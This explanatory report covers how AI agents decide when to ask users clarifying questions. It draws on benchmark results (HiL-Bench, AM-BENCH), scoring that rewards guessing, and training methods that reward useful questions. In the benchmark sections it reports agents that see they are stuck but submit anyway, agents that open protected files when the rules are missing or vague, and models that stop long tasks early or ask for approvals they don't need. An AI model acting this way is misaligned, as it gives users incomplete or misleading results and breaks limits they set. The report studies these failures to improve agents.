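| Weaker model alone | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Coordinator decides when to consult | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| ARIA decides when to consult | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |
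| Stronger model alone | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |

With ARIA, the weaker model closed 44% to 81% of the gap with the stronger model, for less than half the cost of using the stronger model throughout. In software repair, consulting at random times led to nearly as many consultations per task as ARIA (2.5 against 2.8) but far fewer solved tasks. The coordinator consulted only about once every two tasks, and usually late. Each test had only 40 or 50 tasks, which the researchers ran three times. On the command-line tasks, a few fixed rules about when to consult did as well as ARIA.

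The best time to ask varied by task. In software repair, more than half of ARIA's consultations came just before the agent delivered its work, while in customer service 82% came in the middle. Gulati and colleagues also found that late information was still useful in code repair. Asking too early can do harm. Anthropic reports in *Advisor tool*, the documentation for its version, that a reminder to consult raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points. But on tasks where agents usually waited until at least their seventh turn to consult, a reminder before the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic warns that an agent reminded too soon may ask before it has read enough for the advice to be useful.

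Agents also have to use the advice they get, because a manager whose advice was ignored would have good reason to stop answering. In software repair, ignored advice was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures.

### Questions only the user can settle

The adviser in Anthropic's tool reads everything in the agent's session but has no tools of its own, so it can't open another file or contact anyone. It can notice that the request never named a team, but it can't find out which one the manager meant. The retailer's questions could therefore go to different places:

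| Question | Who or what should answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| When does the financial year begin? | The finance calendar | The answer is in writing |
| Why don't the sales figures add up? | A stronger model | It takes skill, and the agent already has the data |
| Did regional sales change how it counts returns? | Someone in regional sales | They know what their team did |
| Which team should get the report? | The manager | It depends on what the manager intended |
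| Is it worth delaying the report to recheck the figures? | The manager | The manager has to answer for the delay or the error |
| May the agent share figures that aren't public yet? | Whoever has authority over them | It is a matter of permission |

A stronger model could still offer an opinion on any of these. If it answers that the report should go to finance because the last one did, the agent might treat the matter as settled. But the answer is only a better-argued guess, so the agent should pass it to the manager as a suggestion.

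The same caution applies to other people's agents. An agent that works for the head of regional sales may know how that team counts returns, but it can't approve the release of unpublished figures unless somebody has given it that authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also expects agents to act increasingly for different people and organizations, whose aims other agents may not know. An agent that asks another agent for advice should therefore consider whose interests the advice serves.

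A stronger model can still save the user time by reviewing the agent's questions before the agent sends them. It could have the agent check the finance calendar first, or turn a vague question into a choice between two teams. Suppose that, in the earlier example, this review removed half the questions and cut the time each remaining one takes from five minutes to three. The manager could then oversee 23 agents instead of 15, while still making every decision that was theirs to make.

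## How well do current agents judge when to ask?

Agents in early 2026 were bad at judging when to ask. On a test of this skill, the best agent completed nine in ten database queries when given full instructions, but only four in ten when it had to work out what to ask. By December 2026, the newest agents were solving more than three-quarters of the tasks on the same test. But how often an agent asks also depends on its harness and on a sentence or two of instructions. Agents also rarely ask about rules that nobody has mentioned.

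### A test with planted gaps

The test, HiL-Bench, comes from Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI models. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues describe it in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026). They started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually complete, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Trained annotators then planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One query is for "overcrowded" schools but doesn't define the word. Another is for statistics on northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

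Reviewers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, such as three retries. They also checked that the models of the time almost always failed if they couldn't ask, and that at least one model usually succeeded when given all the answers.

Many of the gaps appear only as the work proceeds. To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database requests but took away its tools for exploring the database and the firm's business notes. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the request itself. So a manager who asks an agent for all its questions before it starts would hear about few of the gaps.

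The agent asks questions through a tool run by another AI model, which compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". This makes the scores repeatable, but it is unlike asking a colleague. A question about two gaps gets at most one answer, and an overly broad question gets none, whereas a manager might reply, "Do you mean the dates or the team?" Tang and colleagues also found that real users give less complete answers than simulated ones.

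### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything. To penalize that, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that hit a planted gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

If a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, its recall is 80% (4 of 5) and its precision is 8% (4 of 50). An ordinary average of the two would be 44%. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower figure, so the agent scores 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

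Ask-F1 leaves out the stakes and the burden on the user, though the rule for when to ask depends on both. It weights all gaps equally, and it weights all wasted questions equally, whether the user is idle or in a meeting.

### The results in early 2026

The next table gives the main results. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Task and model | Solved with full instructions | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
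|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
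| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

None of the four reached 10% on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with the usual choice, while an undefined business term in a database query is easier to recognize as a gap.

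The solved column makes the agents' judgment look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. If an agent caught each gap independently 80% of the time, it would catch all four gaps in a typical task only 41% of the time. Recall is a fairer measure of noticing, and by that measure Claude found most of the gaps in the database queries and about a third of those in the software tasks.

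Asking more questions didn't always help much. On software tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5, but Claude found only about 50% more gaps.

### Newer models

Later models do much better. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* has a public ranking, and the table compares some of its scores on 5 December 2026 with those in the original paper. The ranking's scores are unlabelled but appear to be the share of all 300 tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

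| Model | December 2026 ranking | Original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% | |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% | |
| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | 9% |

Several older models score 10 to 15 points higher than they did in the paper, and Scale Labs doesn't explain why. Some of the apparent progress may come from a change in the test. But even on the newer figures, the top models score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6, so most of the improvement is probably real.

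It is less certain that all of the improvement comes from better judgment about asking. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers can train on them or on similar tasks, and Trinh and colleagues showed that training with a reward based on Ask-F1 works. Newer models may also be able to guess or find some answers that the models used to check the gaps could not. Scale AI isn't neutral, either. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta, which makes the Muse models, bought 49% of it in 2025. However, the second- and third-place models come from other companies and score within the margin of error of the first.

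The ranking also gives each model a single score and doesn't report precision, so a model could have ranked higher by asking many needless questions. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 62% in the ranking, but many of its questions in Tang and colleagues' planning test were about facts that didn't matter.

### The harness and its instructions

The HiL-Bench instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask about anything it can't resolve itself. Commercial agents often start with less encouragement to ask. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses that programmers use (*HiL-Dynamics*, 2026). Three of these harnesses have a built-in tool for asking the user, but the agents seldom used it. In some cases, the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions after the planning stage.

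Changing the instructions helped some agents more than others. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks as supplied. It solved 53% after the researchers added a separate question tool and told it that it must ask and would fail if it didn't. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, rose from 3% to 15% at most. It responded better when the researchers removed the usual permission to skip a question if it thought the answer was somewhere in the code, which raised its success by about a fifth.

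That last instruction works much better in the test than it would in an office. The annotators made sure that searching could not fill the gaps they left, so an agent loses little by not trying to infer the missing information. At the retailer, an agent following the same instruction would ask the manager when the financial year begins, even though the date is in the finance calendar.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that agents ask well enough and fail mainly at knowing when to ask. This conclusion seems generous, at least given the earlier results, in which 43% to 74% of the agents' questions addressed none of the gaps.

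In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses on a larger scale. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something vague or missing, and ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Asking varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9 points).

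Nearly all of the variation between harnesses came from one, NullClaw, in which agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the other three, they asked in 8.5% to 10.7%. This shows that one harness can more than double how often the same models ask, but not that the choice of harness usually matters more than the choice of model. All the rates may be lower than in ordinary use, since the agents ran unattended with a five-minute limit and nobody replied to their questions.

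How well agents did with complete instructions was a poor guide to how well they did with incomplete ones. Of the five models, the two GPT-5.6 models did best when instructions were complete but were the two worst when they were incomplete. Agents were also inconsistent. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did best with incomplete instructions, solved 39.9% of those tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 11.0% all three times. HiL-Bench counts the best of three attempts, so its scores probably overstate how well an agent does in a single attempt.

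### When nobody has mentioned the rule

Huang and colleagues scored separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it followed the intended rules. A run counted as a success only if the agent did both. The last column estimates how much the success rate would rise if somebody answered the agents' questions. To calculate it, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result under complete instructions.

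| Instructions | Finished the work | Kept the rules | Success | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 points |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Rules vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 points |
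| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

When the rules were vague or missing, agents' completion rate fell by an average of only 2 points, but the rate at which they followed the rules fell by 73 points. A user might not notice the failure, because the output looks complete. For example, an agent that doesn't know the retailer's figures are confidential until Thursday can write a perfect report and send it out two days early.

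When the rules were missing, agents were scored on restrictions nobody had told them about, and some tasks led agents to break them, so the 73 points aren't a good measure of carelessness. In one task, the agent has to find times for a meeting with a customer. The complete version forbids opening certain protected files. The other version omits this rule, removes the warnings from the descriptions of the tools that open those files, and tells the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". Given those instructions, a careful new employee might also open the files.

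The version with vague rules is a better test of judgment. The agent must avoid anything clearly secret, but the tools' descriptions present the protected files as part of submitting the work. This conflict gives the agent a good reason to ask. Agents followed the rules in just under half of these runs.

The estimated gains also show that agents seldom ask about rules. No run succeeded without the rules, so any estimated success must come from runs in which the agent asked. The gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of the runs where the rules were missing. When the goal was missing, the gain was 24.1 points, which means they asked in at least 24% of runs. An agent gets stuck when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry on to the end without knowing about a rule. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what an agent may do and which data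 it may use.

### Do agents take the user's time into account?

HiL-Bench can't show whether an agent stays quiet when it doesn't need to ask, because every task has gaps that only a question can fill. Pu and colleagues included some gaps that agents can fill themselves. Their final collection has 285 incomplete tasks from three existing tests. Agents always failed without the missing detail in 121 tasks, had mixed results in 94, and reliably worked the detail out in 70.

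The table shows how often five models asked a simulated user questions, and how much the answers helped on the tool-use tasks. Gain per question is the rise in the success rate divided by the total number of questions across all runs. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question.

| Model | Asked: tool use | Asked: simulated firm | Asked: code repair | Gain, tool use | Gain per question, tool use |
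|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 32 points | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | | 31 points | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 32 points | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 26 points | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 21 points | 0.15 |

Pu and colleagues describe the asking rates as shares of runs, but the question counts for tool use fit better if each rate is the share of tasks on which a model asked in at least one of its three runs.

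On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 gained as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but needed more than twice as many questions. In code repair, GPT-5.2's readiness to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked few questions and did not improve. Gain per question can also make a model that hardly ever asks look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the simulated firm (0.24), but its total gain there was 4.8 points, or about four tasks out of 85.

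Developers have since replaced all five of these models, and how often models ask can change quickly. GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model here, yet GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 asked the fewest questions of the four models first tested on HiL-Bench. The tests differ, so this may not be a true reversal, but it is a reason not to assume that one company's models will consistently ask few questions or many.

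Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks less when the user's time seems more valuable. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 100 tool-use tasks, three times each, with different notes about the user added to its instructions. Gains here are increases in the average partial-progress score, which was 39.3% when the agent couldn't ask.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score |
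|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| A busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent asked the busy executive less than half as many questions as it asked the waiting user, but kept about two-thirds of the gain. The 124 questions it asked the executive added roughly one task's worth of progress for every 2.5 questions. The 142 extra questions it asked the waiting user added one for every 5.3. If each question takes five minutes of the user's time, the extra questions take about 27 minutes per task completed. That would be worthwhile for a task that takes an afternoon, but not for one that takes ten minutes.

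However, the notes contained instructions as well as descriptions of how busy the user was. The note about the waiting user included "Do not guess", and the one about the executive included instructions to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The agent may simply have followed these instructions. The experiment shows that a short note can change how much an agent asks, but not that the agent weighed the executive's time against the value of an answer.

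Some evidence suggests the agent chose sensibly which questions to drop. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when it could work out the detail and the user was busy. The rates for the other combinations fell in between.

### The same mistakes as newcomers?

*Ambig-SWE* (2025), a study of programming agents, divides the problem into three steps: noticing that something is missing, asking a targeted question, and using the answer. Both agents and new employees can fail at any of these steps.

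In HiL-Bench, the GPT models' main weakness was failing to notice gaps in the information they were given. They asked one or two questions per task when there were nearly four gaps to find. When told to find mentorship badges in a database, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. The surgical residents at the Harvard hospitals had a similar problem, since they thought it was safe not to report most critical events.

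Other agents notice a gap and carry on anyway. Trinh and colleagues used an AI model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and they describe this behaviour as typical of Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude had no way to ask anyone, it recognized that it was stuck and still submitted its work in nine of its 20 failures in one category (45%). When it could ask, it did the same in eight of 20, while GPT-5.3-Codex did so in 12 of 34. The behaviour seems to be real, but these numbers are too small to show that Claude is especially prone to it. A junior doctor who is worried about a patient but doesn't phone the senior is behaving similarly. The doctor may be afraid of looking incompetent, which can't be why an agent does it.

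The third kind of failure is asking vague questions. On database queries, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, and only 36% were on target. Beginning programmers often ask vague questions too. Pu and colleagues found problems with how GPT-5.2 asked its questions in 97% of the runs in which it asked any. The most common problem across the models was combining several questions into one, which isn't always a mistake because it can spare the user a second interruption.

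When a new employee asks a vague question, a colleague usually helps them find the real one by asking what they are trying to do. In HiL-Bench, the agent is told only that its question is irrelevant, and has to work out for itself whether it asked about the wrong thing or asked too broadly.

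## Why do agents guess when they could ask?

Training and testing probably teach AI models to guess. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a question, and people who rate a model's replies may prefer one that answers immediately over one that asks a question first. Newer training methods reward useful questions. Models trained this way ask more, but they sometimes ask even when the request is already clear.

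### How tests reward guessing

Suppose a test includes the request about the quarterly report, and a model has a 20% chance of guessing the right team. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.2 points on average. Replying "I don't know" or asking "Which team do you mean?" earns 0. Even with a 1% chance of being right, the model scores higher on average by guessing.

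In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this reasoning to explain why models state falsehoods confidently. They show that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. If two models know the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher.

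"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular tests and finds that nine use right-or-wrong scoring. In the tenth, an AI model grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with some invented details. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs software and passes if the repaired software passes the project's own checks. An agent that stops to ask how a feature should behave fails because it hasn't repaired anything.

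Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scores can encourage guessing even if nobody wants it. But the argument only shows which behaviour earns the most points, not how much of any particular model's guessing is due to the scores.

Models would probably do some guessing anyway. They first learn to predict text, and no pattern in the text helps them predict a fact that appears only once. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The training text contains nothing at all about which team a manager has in mind today. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but right-or-wrong scoring discourages this.

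### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses

**t / (1 − t)**

points, where t is how confident the model should be before it answers. If p is the chance that its answer is right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average. That is more than 0 only when p is greater than t. The table shows what this does to two guesses.

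| Required confidence (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 80% sure | Average score if 20% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 | −7.0 |

In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested how scoring affects a simple remedy for guessing. They gave four models 4,326 factual questions. In one version, each model answered every question twice and declined to answer if its two answers disagreed. The next table shows average scores with and without this check. The models didn't know about the penalty.

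| Model | No penalty: usual method | No penalty: with the check | Penalty of 1: usual method | Penalty of 1: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced wrong answers in all four models, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it every time. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check improved every model's score.

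Telling the models about the penalty also helped. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so models can guess less when they know the penalty. But they still guessed too often. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. Kaddour and colleagues found the same overconfidence in programming agents.

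Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A manager who writes "Send the quarterly report to the team" doesn't add that a mistake would count nine times as much as a success, so the agent has to judge how much a mistake would matter.

### Why a question should earn more than "I don't know"

In these tests, a question earns the same score as "I don't know" because nobody answers it. In an office, the manager would answer and the agent could finish the job. A fair score for asking would therefore be 1 point, minus a deduction for the user's trouble.

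Suppose the trouble of asking takes 0.2 points off the agent's score and the reply always settles the matter. Asking then earns 0.8, so the agent should guess only if it is more than 80% sure, even with no penalty for a wrong answer. With a 3-point penalty, it should guess only if it is more than 95% sure. The formula Kalai and colleagues propose would let the agent guess above 75%, because it compares guessing with giving up rather than with asking.

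A penalty alone may therefore teach an agent to give up when it should ask. To reward asking, a test also needs somebody to answer questions. HiL-Bench provides one, but a test such as SWE-bench would need a new design as well as a new scoring rule.

Kalai and colleagues also leave out mistakes that depend on what the user meant. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. That answer is no use to the user, but it isn't an error under their definition. The quarterly report is a similar case, because nothing in the manager's message makes either team wrong. The calculations by Kalai and colleagues of how often models make errors therefore don't apply to it directly. The incentive to guess still applies whenever a test accepts only one reading of a request and gives no credit for asking which one is meant.

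### When people rate one reply at a time

Human ratings may be a second reason agents guess. Developers commonly have raters compare possible replies to a conversation, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest that this puts questions at a disadvantage, because a direct answer looks complete and raters can't see the better answer that a question would have led to.

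They present this as speculation, and it may not hold for every rater. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with an assistant that asked questions, but they rated it after receiving a recommendation, so they knew what their answers had led to. Both results make sense if people like the outcome of a good question more than the question itself.

Zhang and colleagues therefore judged each response by the whole exchange it led to. Suppose five people ask who won the football championship, and three mean soccer while two mean American football. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of them. If the model asks which sport they mean and then answers correctly, it satisfies all five, so it learns to prefer asking. If asking and answering directly satisfy equally many people, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

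Zhang and colleagues simulated the people in these exchanges, using real search queries that human annotators had answered differently. They trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 queries. The models' answers matched what different users wanted about 4% to 5% better than those of models trained on single replies. In a version where the model could either ask or answer, the method made that choice about 3% more accurate. These gains are modest, and a factual query is much simpler than a long task in which new questions keep coming up.

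### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations. Its method tests a reply by simulating the next few turns, with an AI model playing the user. The reward depends on whether the conversation achieves the user's goal and how engaging another AI model rates it, with a deduction for length. A question can therefore earn a reward by leading to better work later.

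The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and compared it with the original model, which they tested both with and without an instruction to ask questions.

| Measure | Original model | Told to ask questions | Trained on future turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the intended text (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: tasks passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
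| Mathematics: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: tokens the model wrote per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

The instruction helped a little, but the model sometimes asked unnecessary questions. Training improved results further and shortened the conversations. Wu and colleagues report that task performance improved by 18.5% on average, but this is a relative figure, which makes the gains sound larger than they are. In mathematics, for example, a rise of four percentage points counts as a 32% improvement.

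The method also worked with real people. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write documents with either the trained model or an ordinary one. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. This is better evidence than the simulations, since a model could learn to please a simulated user in ways that annoy a real one. But the trained model also offered suggestions, so the improvement may not be due entirely to its questions.

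### Training on planted gaps

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench, their test with planted gaps, to train a 32-billion-parameter model to ask. They wanted to reward Ask-F1, but a single score at the end of a long task gives a model little guidance on which of its questions were good. So they rewarded each question separately:

- A question that hits a planted gap earns 0.3 points.
- A question that is irrelevant, or repeats one the agent has already settled, loses 0.1.
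- At the end, the agent earns up to 1 more point, according to the share of gaps it found.

They trained the model on 120 tasks of one kind, either database queries or software repairs, and tested it on 30 others. After training, it found more of the gaps, wasted fewer of its questions and completed more tasks. Training on database queries also improved its questions in software repair, and vice versa, though less than training on the same kind of task did. This suggests that at least part of the skill is general.

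However, the reward encourages questions that are unlikely to find a gap. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points plus a quarter of a point at the end. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap, so an agent could waste five questions out of six without lowering its score. A manager would probably lose patience well before that. Every task also contained gaps, so the results don't show whether the trained model refrains from asking when a request is complete.

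### Learning when to ask and what to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) includes clear requests in training. Its method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer.

One reward is for asking useful questions. Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. If the model asks for more context, the user may just repeat the request. If it asks which year, the reply identifies the right figure. To measure how useful a question is, CIGAsk uses a second copy of the model that doesn't change during training. The reward is based on how much the user's reply increases this copy's probability of finding the correct answer.

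The other reward depends on when the model asks. The model gains 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear request. It earns nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

The next table shows what each reward contributed in a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 1,952 questions about company finances. The last column gives a score out of 1 for how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones.

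| Extra rewards in training | Asked about ambiguous requests | Asked about clear requests | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| Only what to ask | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Only when to ask | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The reward for when to ask made the model ask much more often, including when it didn't need to. Only about 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous. Given 1,000 requests, the fully trained model would ask questions on roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, so about six in ten of its questions would be unnecessary.

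The size of the rewards may partly explain this. Taken alone, the reward for when to ask makes a question worthwhile if the request has more than a one-in-three chance of being ambiguous. The reward for what to ask usually adds to the incentive to ask.

But over-asking isn't inevitable. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to a different base model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked a clarifying question in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. By the same calculation, about one in six of its questions would be unnecessary.

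Li and colleagues also say that their method transfers to other collections of questions, but for the two others with ambiguous requests, they retrained the model using the same method. They tested the trained model on two collections it had never seen, where it asked for clarification on 5.6% of trivia questions and 9.4% of search queries. They take these low rates as a sign of restraint. However, Zhang and colleagues report that annotators judged about 56% of queries from the same search collection to be ambiguous, so the model may have missed many questions it should have asked.

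The training also depended on a simulated user who understood the questions. When a much weaker AI model played the user, the trained agent asked about only 46.2% of ambiguous requests. In a check of eight of the weaker model's replies, only one was consistent with what the user wanted. Real people often leave out what an agent needs to know, and may cause similar trouble.

### Questions that people can answer

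An agent can also ask for something important that the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters* by removing details from bug reports and measuring which omissions did the most harm. Missing error messages seemed to matter most, although the ranking was uncertain.

They then compared questions that could be answered from the original report with questions that couldn't. People who report a fault can usually share an error message or say which version they use, but they are unlikely to know the order in which hidden parts of the program run.

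Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Clariti, to ask questions before a separate agent began the repair. Its reward gave equal weight to whether the questions avoided repeating the report, whether they were specific and varied, whether they were answerable, and whether they asked about the most important details. They didn't reward successful repairs directly, because running the whole repair to judge each set of questions would have taken too much computing.

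The table shows results on 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Who asked the questions | Repairs completed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti made only three more repairs than GPT-5, so the two were about equally good. The more useful result is that Clariti asked 41% fewer questions. For one report, it asked none, while GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer.

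Even so, only about 37% of Clariti's questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the short one. GPT-5's figure was almost the same. When the researchers trained Clariti without the reward for answerable questions, the repair rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions clutter the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain the whole drop.

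The training and test reports came from different software projects, so Clariti hadn't simply memorized what to ask about each project. Nobody has shown that its skill carries over to other kinds of work. Its preference for error messages wouldn't help with the quarterly report, but checking whether the user can answer still would. The manager knows which team should get the report but may not know which database table holds the sales figures.

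### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't want their models to guess constantly. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, as Kalai and colleagues report. They call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which determines when a model should guess. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and no answer earns zero. If a wrong answer loses a hundredth of a point, a model should guess whenever it is more than 1% sure. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the model needs to be 90% sure. Both scoring schemes fit the ranking. It is also unclear where a clarifying question belongs in the ranking.

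Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the company's advice to developers focuses more on agents that stop too readily. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, its November 2026 guide to that model, warns that the model sometimes ends a long task early, perhaps with a list of remaining work or an offer to continue. This happens more often at the lower effort settings, which make the model think less. The guide suggests adding an instruction that begins "Please avoid stopping while you still owe work the user asked for." It also has advice for agents that request approvals they don't need.

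These documents don't necessarily conflict. An offer to continue gives the user nothing to decide, while a question about which team should get the report asks for a real decision. But an agent told to keep going might avoid both. A developer who gives that instruction should also say that the agent may stop for a decision only the user can make.

None of these policies specifies how heavily to penalize a wrong answer or an unnecessary question. Developers have to choose those penalties in training, and the choice can affect a model's behavior more than the written policy does. A developer could sincerely tell a model to ask about ambiguity and then train it on thousands of tasks in which asking earns no reward.

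### Scoring and face cost

Scoring can deter an agent from asking much as fear of losing face deters a person. Someone who would benefit from the question discourages it, often without meaning to. For example, a surgeon wants to hear when a patient is getting worse but snaps at the resident who calls. Developers do the same when they want a careful agent but score it in a way that rewards guessing.

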